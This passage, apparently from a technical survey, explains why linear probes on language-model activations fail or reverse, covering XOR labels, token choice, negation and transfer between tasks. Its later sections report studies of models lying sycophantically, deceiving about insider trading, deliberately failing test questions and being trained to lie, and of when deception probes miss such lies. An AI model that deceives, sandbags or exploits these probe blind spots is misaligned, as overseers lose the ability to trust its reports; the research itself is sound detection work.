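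Near-copies with opposite labels are a likely cause of a score near chance. A description that is correct for one problem can serve as the irrelevant description for another, so the same text may occur with both labels. The post says that the activation came from the last token of the description but doesn't say whether the description came before the problem. If it did, the activation could not reflect the problem, because information in this kind of model only moves from earlier tokens to later ones. Two uses of the same description would then have identical activations, and the probe could not have told them apart.

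Two other results in the post fit this explanation. The relevance directions had a cosine similarity of exactly 0 with every coherence direction and with each other. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have similarities with a magnitude of around 0.04, and exact zeros are more likely if all the weights were zero. As in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, the weights would be zero if the class averages were equal, which would happen if every description appeared equally often with each label.

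The other clue comes from a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, where the AUROC for relevance was 0.45 to 0.62 on the same 40 examples used to fit the probe. With 2,048 entries per activation, a linear probe should separate 40 distinct examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Scores this low suggest that examples with opposite labels had nearly the same activations, or that the fit failed. An earlier run on the small model, also scored on its own 40 training examples, gave 0.85. The post attributes this score to overfitting, but a probe with 768 weights could have separated 40 distinct examples perfectly.

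A better version would keep all uses of a description in the same fold and probe a token that comes after both the description and the problem. The test would still be weak with this much data. The 126 examples are six variants of each of 21 pairs. An AUROC of 0.50 would have a 90% upper limit of 0.58 if all the examples were independent, but about 0.71 if the six variants always succeeded or failed together. Each probe would also have only about 100 training examples. By the idealized formula above, a probe trained on that many would reach about 60% accuracy even if the best direction in the model's activations were 80% accurate.

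## What can hide a property from a linear probe?

A linear probe can score at chance on a property that the activations fully determine, even with plenty of data and good labels. The label may depend on a combination of features that no weighted sum captures. The information may also be at another token, or in how the activation changes between layers. A different probe can find the property in each case, but a more powerful probe may also compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations.

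### A label that combines two features

Suppose a model solves word problems that call for either adding or subtracting. The first entry of its activation is +1 if the current step adds and −1 if it subtracts. The second is +1 if the problem calls for adding and −1 if it calls for subtracting. The step is right when the two entries match.

| Step | Problem calls for | Activation | Step is | Linear score | Small network's score |
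|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | Adding | (1, 1) | Right | w₁ + w₂ | 2 |
| Subtracts | Subtracting | (−1, −1) | Right | −(w₁ + w₂) | 2 |
| Adds | Subtracting | (1, −1) | Wrong | w₁ − w₂ | 0 |
| Subtracts | Adding | (−1, 1) | Wrong | −(w₁ − w₂) | 0 |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Bhandari and colleagues' True/False labels have the same structure. In both cases, each class has two scores of equal size and opposite sign, so a linear probe's AUROC is 0.5 for any weights.

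A network with two hidden units separates the classes perfectly. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and their sum is 2 for right steps and 0 for wrong ones.

Accuracy can be misleading on XOR labels. A linear probe that adds the two entries and labels a step right only if the sum exceeds 1 classifies three of the four cases correctly, so its accuracy is 75%, but its AUROC is still 0.5. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the combination as a direction.

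### Do models compute the combination themselves?

A linear probe would succeed if the model had already compared the two features and stored the result along a separate direction. Models do this for some useful combinations. For example, the truth of a statement like "Paris is not in France" depends on both whether the city is in that country and whether the sentence contains "not", and linear probes can detect the truth of such statements in larger models.

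It is less clear whether models also compute combinations they have no use for. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that neural networks might commonly compute XORs of features. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* doubted this and tried to disprove it in a LessWrong post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, by putting "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the "Alice" prefix or the word "not". The model has no obvious use for this XOR, and the author conceded that Shah had been right.

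A control with shuffled weights suggests that the combination came from something the model had learned. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they didn't beat the 75% baseline for the combination.

The replies to the post include weaker results. One commenter combined the Alice/Bob prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, no better than the baseline. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. So linear probes can read some arbitrary combinations of features in some models, but a researcher can't assume this for any particular label.

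These combinations may be a by-product of other computation. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on 100 on-off inputs, with three on at a time. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, the network had to output whether both were on. It had only 1,000 neurons in the main setup, so each neuron had to help compute the outputs for many pairs.

The trained network used just two values for the weights between inputs and neurons, roughly 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. Leaving the other inputs aside, their approximate outputs are:

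| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C | Both on | Exactly one on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On | Off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On | On | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum 4(A + C − B1 − B2) gives "both on", the function the network was trained to compute. Newgas points out that weighted sums of the same neurons can also give any other function of the two inputs. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) gives "exactly one on", so a linear probe could recover that function even though the network was never trained on it.

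According to the same table, a probe for "exactly one on" needs weights at least twice as large overall as a probe for a single input. Large weights amplify the noise from other inputs, and the L2 penalty in logistic regression discourages them. A heavily penalized probe could therefore miss a combination that a lightly penalized one would find. This is consistent with the results for the city statements, where "Alice" and "not" were among the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction on.

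### Information at other tokens

A probe may also fail because it is applied to the wrong token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, would eventually choose on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam benchmark. The label was the model's own choice, right or wrong. The probes made this prediction at every position in the reasoning trace, and the researchers averaged accuracy over all positions in a trace and then over 528 held-out questions.

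They compared a linear probe on a single token's activation with an attention probe, which pools all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, an attention probe gives each option the score

score = Σ αₜ (w·hₜ), with αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ),

where hₜ is the activation at token t. Each option has its own weights w, as in a linear probe. The second learned vector, q, determines how much each token counts, and the shares αₜ add up to 1.

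| Probe, best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.2% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.9% |
| Attention probe | 88.0% |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. A probe on a comma in the middle of a calculation may find little about the answer, even if the activation at an earlier token contains it. Cox and colleagues report a consistent result: linear probes at the last token before the reasoning often predicted the final answer well, although they tested different models and tasks.

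The size of the gap is less certain, because Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with settings they had chosen for the attention probe. Settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe scored only 25.5% with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001. In a 14-billion-parameter model, attention probes failed at most layers, which the researchers suspect was due to unstable training rather than missing information. A linear probe with settings chosen for it might have scored higher than 31.9%, though probably not by enough to close the 56-point gap.

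The random-label result can't show that the attention probe extracts information rather than computing the answer itself, although the paper argues that it does. Nobody can predict random labels for new questions, so a probe that solved the questions by itself would fail on them too. Comparing the probe with a language model that read the text doesn't settle the matter either. Early in the traces, the language model predicted the final choice much less well than the probe did, but it had been instructed not to solve the question. The probe's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is better evidence. It reached 68% there without further training, so it had learned something more general than the content of its training questions.

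### Information in the change between layers

Some information may be easier to find by comparing layers than by probing one alone. Suppose one entry of the activation at layer 19 varies with the wording of a text, with a standard deviation of 10. Layer 20 then adds 1 to it if an answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A probe on that entry at layer 20 would reach an AUROC of only about 0.56, because the variation from wording is much larger than the difference between right and wrong answers. Subtracting the layer 19 value leaves 1 or −1, so a probe on the difference would reach an AUROC of 1.

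Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, built a detector on this idea. A model processes a question followed by a candidate answer, and the detector's input is the change at every token and layer:

d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ).

An LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, takes in all these changes in order and outputs the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. Their linear probe used the middle layer's activation at the answer's last token.

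A later paper from the same institute, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), argues that subtracting layers removes useful information along with the wording. It therefore adds two inputs to those the LSTM uses. The first is a coarse location, given by whichever of 128 learned reference points is nearest to the activation at the answer's last token. The second is the direction of the activations at six layers. The paper also retrained the original LSTM detector and compared it with a linear probe at the layer that did best on validation data.

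The table shows the detectors' average accuracy on benchmarks they were not trained on. All results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The two papers used different test benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a paper.

| Training benchmark | 1st paper: linear | 1st paper: LSTM | 2nd paper: linear | 2nd paper: LSTM | 2nd paper: three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
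| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 59.2 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

The three-input detector beats the linear probe by 10 to 21 points. The evidence for using the changes alone is weaker, because with ARC-Challenge as the training data, the LSTM beat the linear probe by 9 points in the first paper but trailed it by 1 in the second.

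Damirchi and colleagues' controls also cast doubt on whether the subtraction helps. They trained the same LSTM on the activations without subtracting anything. It scored higher than the original after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), about the same after ARC-Easy, and lower after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). Using many layers seems to matter more. With ARC-Challenge, an LSTM restricted to the middle layer scored 70.4%, no better than the linear probe. Order matters too, since a network that averaged the changes scored only 73.2%.

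None of these experiments shows that a linear classifier can't use the information. The change between two layers is a weighted sum of their activations, so a linear probe on the concatenated activations of both layers could use it. That would be a fairer comparison than a probe on one layer.

Both papers describe their detectors as judging reasoning, but the labels show whether a supplied answer is right, and most of those answers are short and have no written steps.

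### Finding information or learning the task

A more powerful probe can succeed where a linear one fails because it learns the task itself. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found linear probes more selective than neural-network probes at predicting a word's dictionary form and its inflection, although the difference was close to zero for some models.

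The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe on this model. The three-input detector averaged 73.1% on the eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for choosing the answer with the highest probability per token under the model. The detector may have found knowledge that the model doesn't use in its output, or it may have learned to recognize good answers from its own training. Its success on new benchmarks rules out memorized answers, but it could still be relying on patterns common to how people write tests.

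*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* tests how well a rule of always choosing the shortest answer performs on each benchmark. The rule scores 88.8% on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, so the paper excludes both datasets. It scores below chance on the remaining benchmarks, which the paper treats as a pass. But on OpenBookQA it scores only 3.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Unless ties in length explain that figure, the right answer there is rarely the shortest, and a detector could gain by avoiding short answers.

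A more direct control would be to train the same detector on activations from a model with random weights, or on the token vectors before the first layer. If the detector did equally well on those, the trained model's computation would have contributed nothing to its accuracy.

The idea of usable information makes this dispute more precise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted message, because unlimited computation could break the code, but it is useless to anyone who can't break it.

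Their measure therefore depends on a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on the label Y without any input, and H(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve with the input X. The usable information is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the adding and subtracting example, right and wrong steps are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give every step a 0.5 probability of being right, so H(Y|X) is also 1 bit and the usable information is 0. For the small network, given the same activations, H(Y|X) is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

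Computation can never increase Shannon information about a label, but it can make existing information more usable, as decryption does (*Data Checklist*, 2024). This is why Alain and Bengio's probes could improve with depth in a network with random weights.

Even a feature that a model stores by simple addition may not be fully available to a linear probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that are represented linearly from those that are also accessible linearly. Suppose an activation is a single number, x + 2y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The number determines x exactly, since x is 1 when the number is odd and 0 when it is even. But a linear probe for x has an AUROC of only 0.75, because y changes the number by 2 and x changes it by only 1.

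A larger class of predictors isn't automatically better. Xu and colleagues note that an overly simple class can miss the relationship and a complex one can overfit.

### What to check after a null result

In a hypothetical study, probes reach an AUROC of 0.97 for statement truth and 0.52 for rated reasoning. The truth probe used short statements and the activation at the closing full stop. For reasoning, another language model rated 10,000 traces, one per problem, and called half of them sound. The reasoning probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation at layer 20, trained on 8,000 traces and tested on the other 2,000. The 95% interval for its AUROC is about 0.49 to 0.55, so sample size is not the main worry.

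The checks below start with problems that would make the later checks pointless.

1. **Positive control.** The truth score shows that the method works on short statements, not on long traces. The researchers should use the same traces, token, layer and split to predict something that the activation almost certainly reflects, such as whether the final answer is even. If that probe fails too, they probably have a bug, such as activations from the wrong token, and the 0.52 shows nothing about reasoning. A more sensitive control adds a small fixed vector to the activations of a random half of the traces, just large enough for an ideal probe to reach 0.65. If the probe misses this planted signal, it could have missed a real one of the same size.

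2. **Label agreement.** A second, independent rater judges a few hundred of the traces. With 90% agreement, and if the raters' errors are random, the upper limit of 0.55 hardly changes. With 55% agreement, the same score would be compatible with an AUROC of about 0.64 against error-free labels. The researchers should then fix the rating instructions before trying more probes.

3. **Learning curve.** The researchers refit the probe on 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 traces, tuning the penalty each time. A rising score means that the probe needs more data. They should also look at the training score. If a probe with 4,096 weights and almost no penalty can't fit 1,000 distinct traces perfectly, the fitting procedure has failed.

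4. **Other layers and tokens.** They try every layer at the last token, then the ends of individual steps, then several layers joined together, and finally an attention probe. If a linear probe succeeds somewhere on fresh data, the original study looked in the wrong place. If only the attention probe succeeds, the information is probably spread over tokens or moves from trace to trace. Failure partway through a trace means little if the rating depends on steps the model hasn't yet written.

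5. **A non-linear probe.** Suppose a small neural network scores 0.80 where linear probes stay near 0.5. The label then probably depends on a combination of features, provided the same network fails on activations from a model with random weights. If it also scores 0.80 there, it has learned to judge the text by itself. A failure would extend the null result to small networks, but only weakly. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairs of entries, and 8,000 traces may be too few to find the pair that matters.

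6. **Text baseline.** A word-count classifier and a capable language model try to predict the ratings from the text alone. If one of them reaches 0.80, the ratings are predictable and the text contains the evidence, so the probes missed something or the probed model failed to make it usable. If both stay near 0.5, the ratings may be mostly arbitrary, or too hard for any of these methods.

The text baseline is also useful if a probe succeeds in one of the earlier checks. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends usable information to several inputs, so it can measure what activations add to a baseline. The researchers would fit one classifier on the text features alone and another on the text features plus the activations. If the second doesn't have a lower loss on new traces, the probe has found nothing beyond what the text features provide.

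## Why do probes fail or reverse on new data?

Probes often fail on new data because another feature always accompanied the property in their training examples. If the two no longer occur together in the new data, a probe's AUROC may stay high, fall to about 0.5 or drop close to 0, depending on how heavily the probe relied on each.

A probe with an AUROC near 0 on new data separates the two classes as well as one with an AUROC near 1, but it ranks them in reverse, so flipping its sign corrects it. At 0.5, flipping the sign doesn't help because the probe's direction can't rank the new examples, though another direction might. A reversed probe is still a serious problem because nobody can detect the reversal without labeled examples of the new kind.

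An AUROC of 0.5 can also result when a probe succeeds on some statements and reverses on others. Suppose a probe gives true affirmative statements +1 and false ones −1, but does the opposite for statements containing "not". Its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements, 0 on the negated ones and 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two.

### Statements with "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifier for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The training data covered other topics and contained few negations. The classifier was 81–83% accurate on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56% when the statements were negated.

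Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the classifier had probably learned something that accompanies truth in the training sentences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

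The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so the classifier could fit nearly all of it without handling negation correctly. Haller and colleagues later found that negation did not lower the AUROC of a neural-network probe trained on the negated statements. The activations therefore separate true negations from false ones, at least in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the failure probably came from the trained classifier.

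Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t(G) + τ·p·t(P).

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t(G) points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t(P) also points toward the true statements when they are affirmative, but toward the false ones when they are negated.

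In this model, truth shifts an affirmative statement by t(G) + t(P), so a difference-of-means probe fitted only on affirmative statements has that direction. Truth shifts a negated statement by t(G) − t(P). Measured from the dataset average, a true negated statement therefore scores

(t(G) + t(P)) · (t(G) − t(P)) = ‖t(G)‖² − ‖t(P)‖².

The probe transfers if t(G) is longer and reverses if t(P) is longer. With t(G) at length 1 and perpendicular to t(P), the scores are:

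| Length of t(P) | True affirmative statement | True negated statement | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Transfers |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Chance |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | Reverses |

Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but was close to 0% accurate on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe isolate the general direction, which explains why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when they added negated statements.

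The balance between the two directions changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

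At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. If these shares are proportional to squared length, t(P) was about twice as long as t(G), as in the last row of the table. At layer 12 the shares were equal, at about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 may therefore reflect a transitional stage in the model's computation. A researcher would report a reversal after testing only layer 7, but good transfer after testing only a layer beyond 12.

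### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a broader test, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It covers five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
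- **Ethical:** whether an action is generally considered acceptable.

The dataset has about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth and 4,000 for the fifth, ethical truth. The researchers fitted logistic regression probes to each statement's layer 33 activations, averaged over its tokens. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

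The researchers also built two datasets of lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a multiple-choice science question without any hint. It then saw the same question from a user whose biography claimed relevant expertise and who preferred a particular answer. The response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

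For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then violated the user's expectation, so the researchers labeled them as lies and labeled false statements as honest.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other kinds | High |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lying | About 0.55 |
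| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| Everything together | New examples of everything | High |

The reversal in the third row follows partly from the labels. A probe that detected only whether a statement was literally true would learn to label true statements as lies, and would then rank ordinary statements backwards. Flipping the sign of the probe in that row would raise its score from 0.28 to 0.72, so its direction carries some information about ordinary truth.

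The 0.55 for sycophantic lying is harder to interpret. A model that changes its answer to match a user who claims to be a physics professor may have been persuaded. In that case the new answer isn't a lie in the usual sense, and a truth probe shouldn't flag it. The model's original answer shows how it would respond without the user's opinion, but not what its activations represent once that opinion is in the prompt. A probe trained on the sycophancy data could succeed by detecting only that the user's answer differs from the one the model would otherwise give.

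Training after the text-prediction stage seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which have not had this later training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behavior. In the Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a heavier penalty.

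### When two directions are really alike

Cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare the directions of probes, can mislead because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two probes may differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and those differences barely affect their scores.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the similarity by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

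cos(Σ) = (w(A) · Σw(B)) / √[(w(A) · Σw(A)) × (w(B) · Σw(B))].

Suppose the first entry of an activation has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, which varies independently, has one of 0.1. Take one probe with weights (1, 5) and another with weights (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, which suggests that they give nearly opposite scores. The weighted similarity is

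(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995.

The probes in fact rank examples almost identically, because nearly all the variation is in the first entry.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The term w(A) · Σw(B) is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted similarity is the correlation between those scores. This makes the close fit less surprising, because if one probe separates the test data almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate closely with its scores will do well too. The formula is useful for comparing directions, but it can't predict failure on an unlabeled kind of data, because it needs a probe already trained on that data.

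### One truth direction or many?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models have a separate truth direction for each task. They studied answer correctness on seven datasets, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but usually transferred poorly between those sets and biology or math. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar pairs tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

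They also fitted sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Most pairs shared less than 15% of the entries they used. But sparse probes can look more different than they are, because if two entries carry nearly the same information, the penalty may keep one of them in one task and the other in a different task.

A cosine of 0.5 is also far from orthogonal here, because the activations have 3,584 entries and random directions in a space that large typically have cosines of about 0.02. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the ordinary cosine was near zero even between definitional and empirical truth, which had a transfer AUROC of 0.99.

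Similarities closer to zero appear in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which compares correctness directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. Small training sets can produce such numbers even when the underlying direction is the same. In the idealized case used earlier for training set size, the expected similarity between two difference-of-means probes fitted on separate samples from one task is about

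m² / (m² + d/n).

With m = 0.84, d = 4,096 and n = 100, this is only 0.02. Real activations are less noisy in most directions, but researchers should still compare probes trained on two halves of the same task's data before calling directions from different tasks orthogonal.

The stronger evidence for separate directions comes from training on several tasks. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, its AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the seventh. Neither restricting the probe to a weighted sum of the six single-task probes nor using a larger non-linear classifier solved the problem. Training one probe on all seven tasks worked nearly as well as training a separate probe for each, but so did adding the seven separate probes together.

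*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* answers that failed transfer doesn't prove that a shared direction is absent. A probe trained on one task may mix a general direction with a specific one, as probes trained on affirmative statements do. The objection is correct, and negation is a proven example. But the success of joint training doesn't prove that the model has a shared truth feature either. Suppose truth shifts only the first entry of the activation in task A, only the second in task B and only the third in task C:

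| Weights | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), trained on A | Succeeds | Chance | Chance |
| (0, 1, 0), trained on B | Chance | Succeeds | Chance |
| (1, 1, 0), trained on both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Chance |

The third probe adds together a separate signal for each task, so it works on every task it was trained on even though the tasks have nothing in common. Distinguishing such a sum from a shared feature requires testing the probe on a task left out of training. Azizian and colleagues' results on left-out tasks are evidence against a fully shared feature, but Liu and colleagues' probes, trained jointly on about 40 datasets, transferred moderately well to new kinds of task. Most plausibly, tasks share part of the signal and each also has a part of its own.

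Erasure experiments support this mixed picture. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* repeatedly fitted a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on concealed insider trading. After removing the shared directions, the paper still found others that were accurate on one domain and near chance on the rest. When it removed the information about one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked, but they now transferred to some domains and not to others.

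Probes for answer correctness may also transfer worse than probes for statement truth because they can score well by detecting hard questions. Trivia questions and math problems are probably hard for different reasons, so part of the failure that Azizian and colleagues observed may be unrelated to truth.

Poor transfer is a problem for anyone using a probe to approve answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that the probe approved below 30% on tasks left out of training. With the ordinary threshold, the average share was 34%, and in the worst fifth of cases it was at least 69%. A more cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then approved only 24% of the right answers, down from 52%.

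### Typos, rewording and instructions

A trained probe may fail on altered text because its direction no longer fits the activations, or because the activations themselves no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on every altered version of the statements and still found lower scores with typos and unusual word order, which points to the second cause. The AUROC fell further when the model assigned the altered text a lower probability. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC much more than the change in probability would predict, although machine translation may have changed the meaning of some statements.

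These drops occurred across four model families. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, since the neural-network probe degraded fastest on Llama 3.1 70B. On MMLU exam questions, the decline was just as steep for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. A model can therefore answer a question correctly and still lose much of the truth signal when the wording changes.

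Probes can also fail when the text around a statement changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, asking "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the best probe directions almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. Probes fitted without the question then lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Task difficulty also limits transfer between tasks, but adding the question could improve it. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to city statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), probe outputs often change even when the added context should be irrelevant to the statement's truth.

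### Probes for deception

The most impressive transfer results for deception come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same true fact as its response in both cases, so the training data contained no actual deception. They fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations on that fact, leaving out the last five tokens so that the sentence could still have ended in a falsehood.

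They tested the probe on responses that the model itself had generated:

| Scenario | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade based on insider information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering a manager's follow-up question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Deliberately failing test questions | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

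When its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. But it also often flagged honest responses in these scenarios, so it was partly detecting that the situation involved deception. A probe two layers later caught almost none of the deceptive responses in either insider trading test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the deception was generally obvious from the full transcript, so these tests don't show that a probe could catch a lie that a reader would miss.

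A later test used the same role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging responses with five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters). Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC on held-out examples from the training dataset was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, but across the 30 transfer tests it was 0.468.

Although the average is near 0.5, some probes reversed strongly. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, so flipping the sign would have given 0.73 to 0.84. The role-playing responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging ones answer multiple-choice questions, and this difference in format could explain part of the reversal. These results don't contradict those for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the small models processed text that the large one had written and their probes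 had different training data.

Deception probes can also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. A probe that responds mainly to the prompt would do poorly on that comparison because the prompt is the same for both kinds of answer.

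Models trained to lie are another hard case. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and 13 models trained to lie. Cooney could check what the 13 trained models believed because they wrote out their real beliefs in their reasoning traces. On instructed lies, the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which weights honest and dishonest responses equally, was between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for the methods based on activations or output probabilities. A language model that read the reasoning traces reached 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

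### When truth and the answer always coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a probe score below chance on a deceptive model, a result that might otherwise suggest the model has learned to hide the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

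| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels for both, so the data can't determine which of the two it detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals the labels are always opposite, and so the probe's two scores there must satisfy

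AUROC(required answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

An AUROC of 0 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 1 for the required answer.

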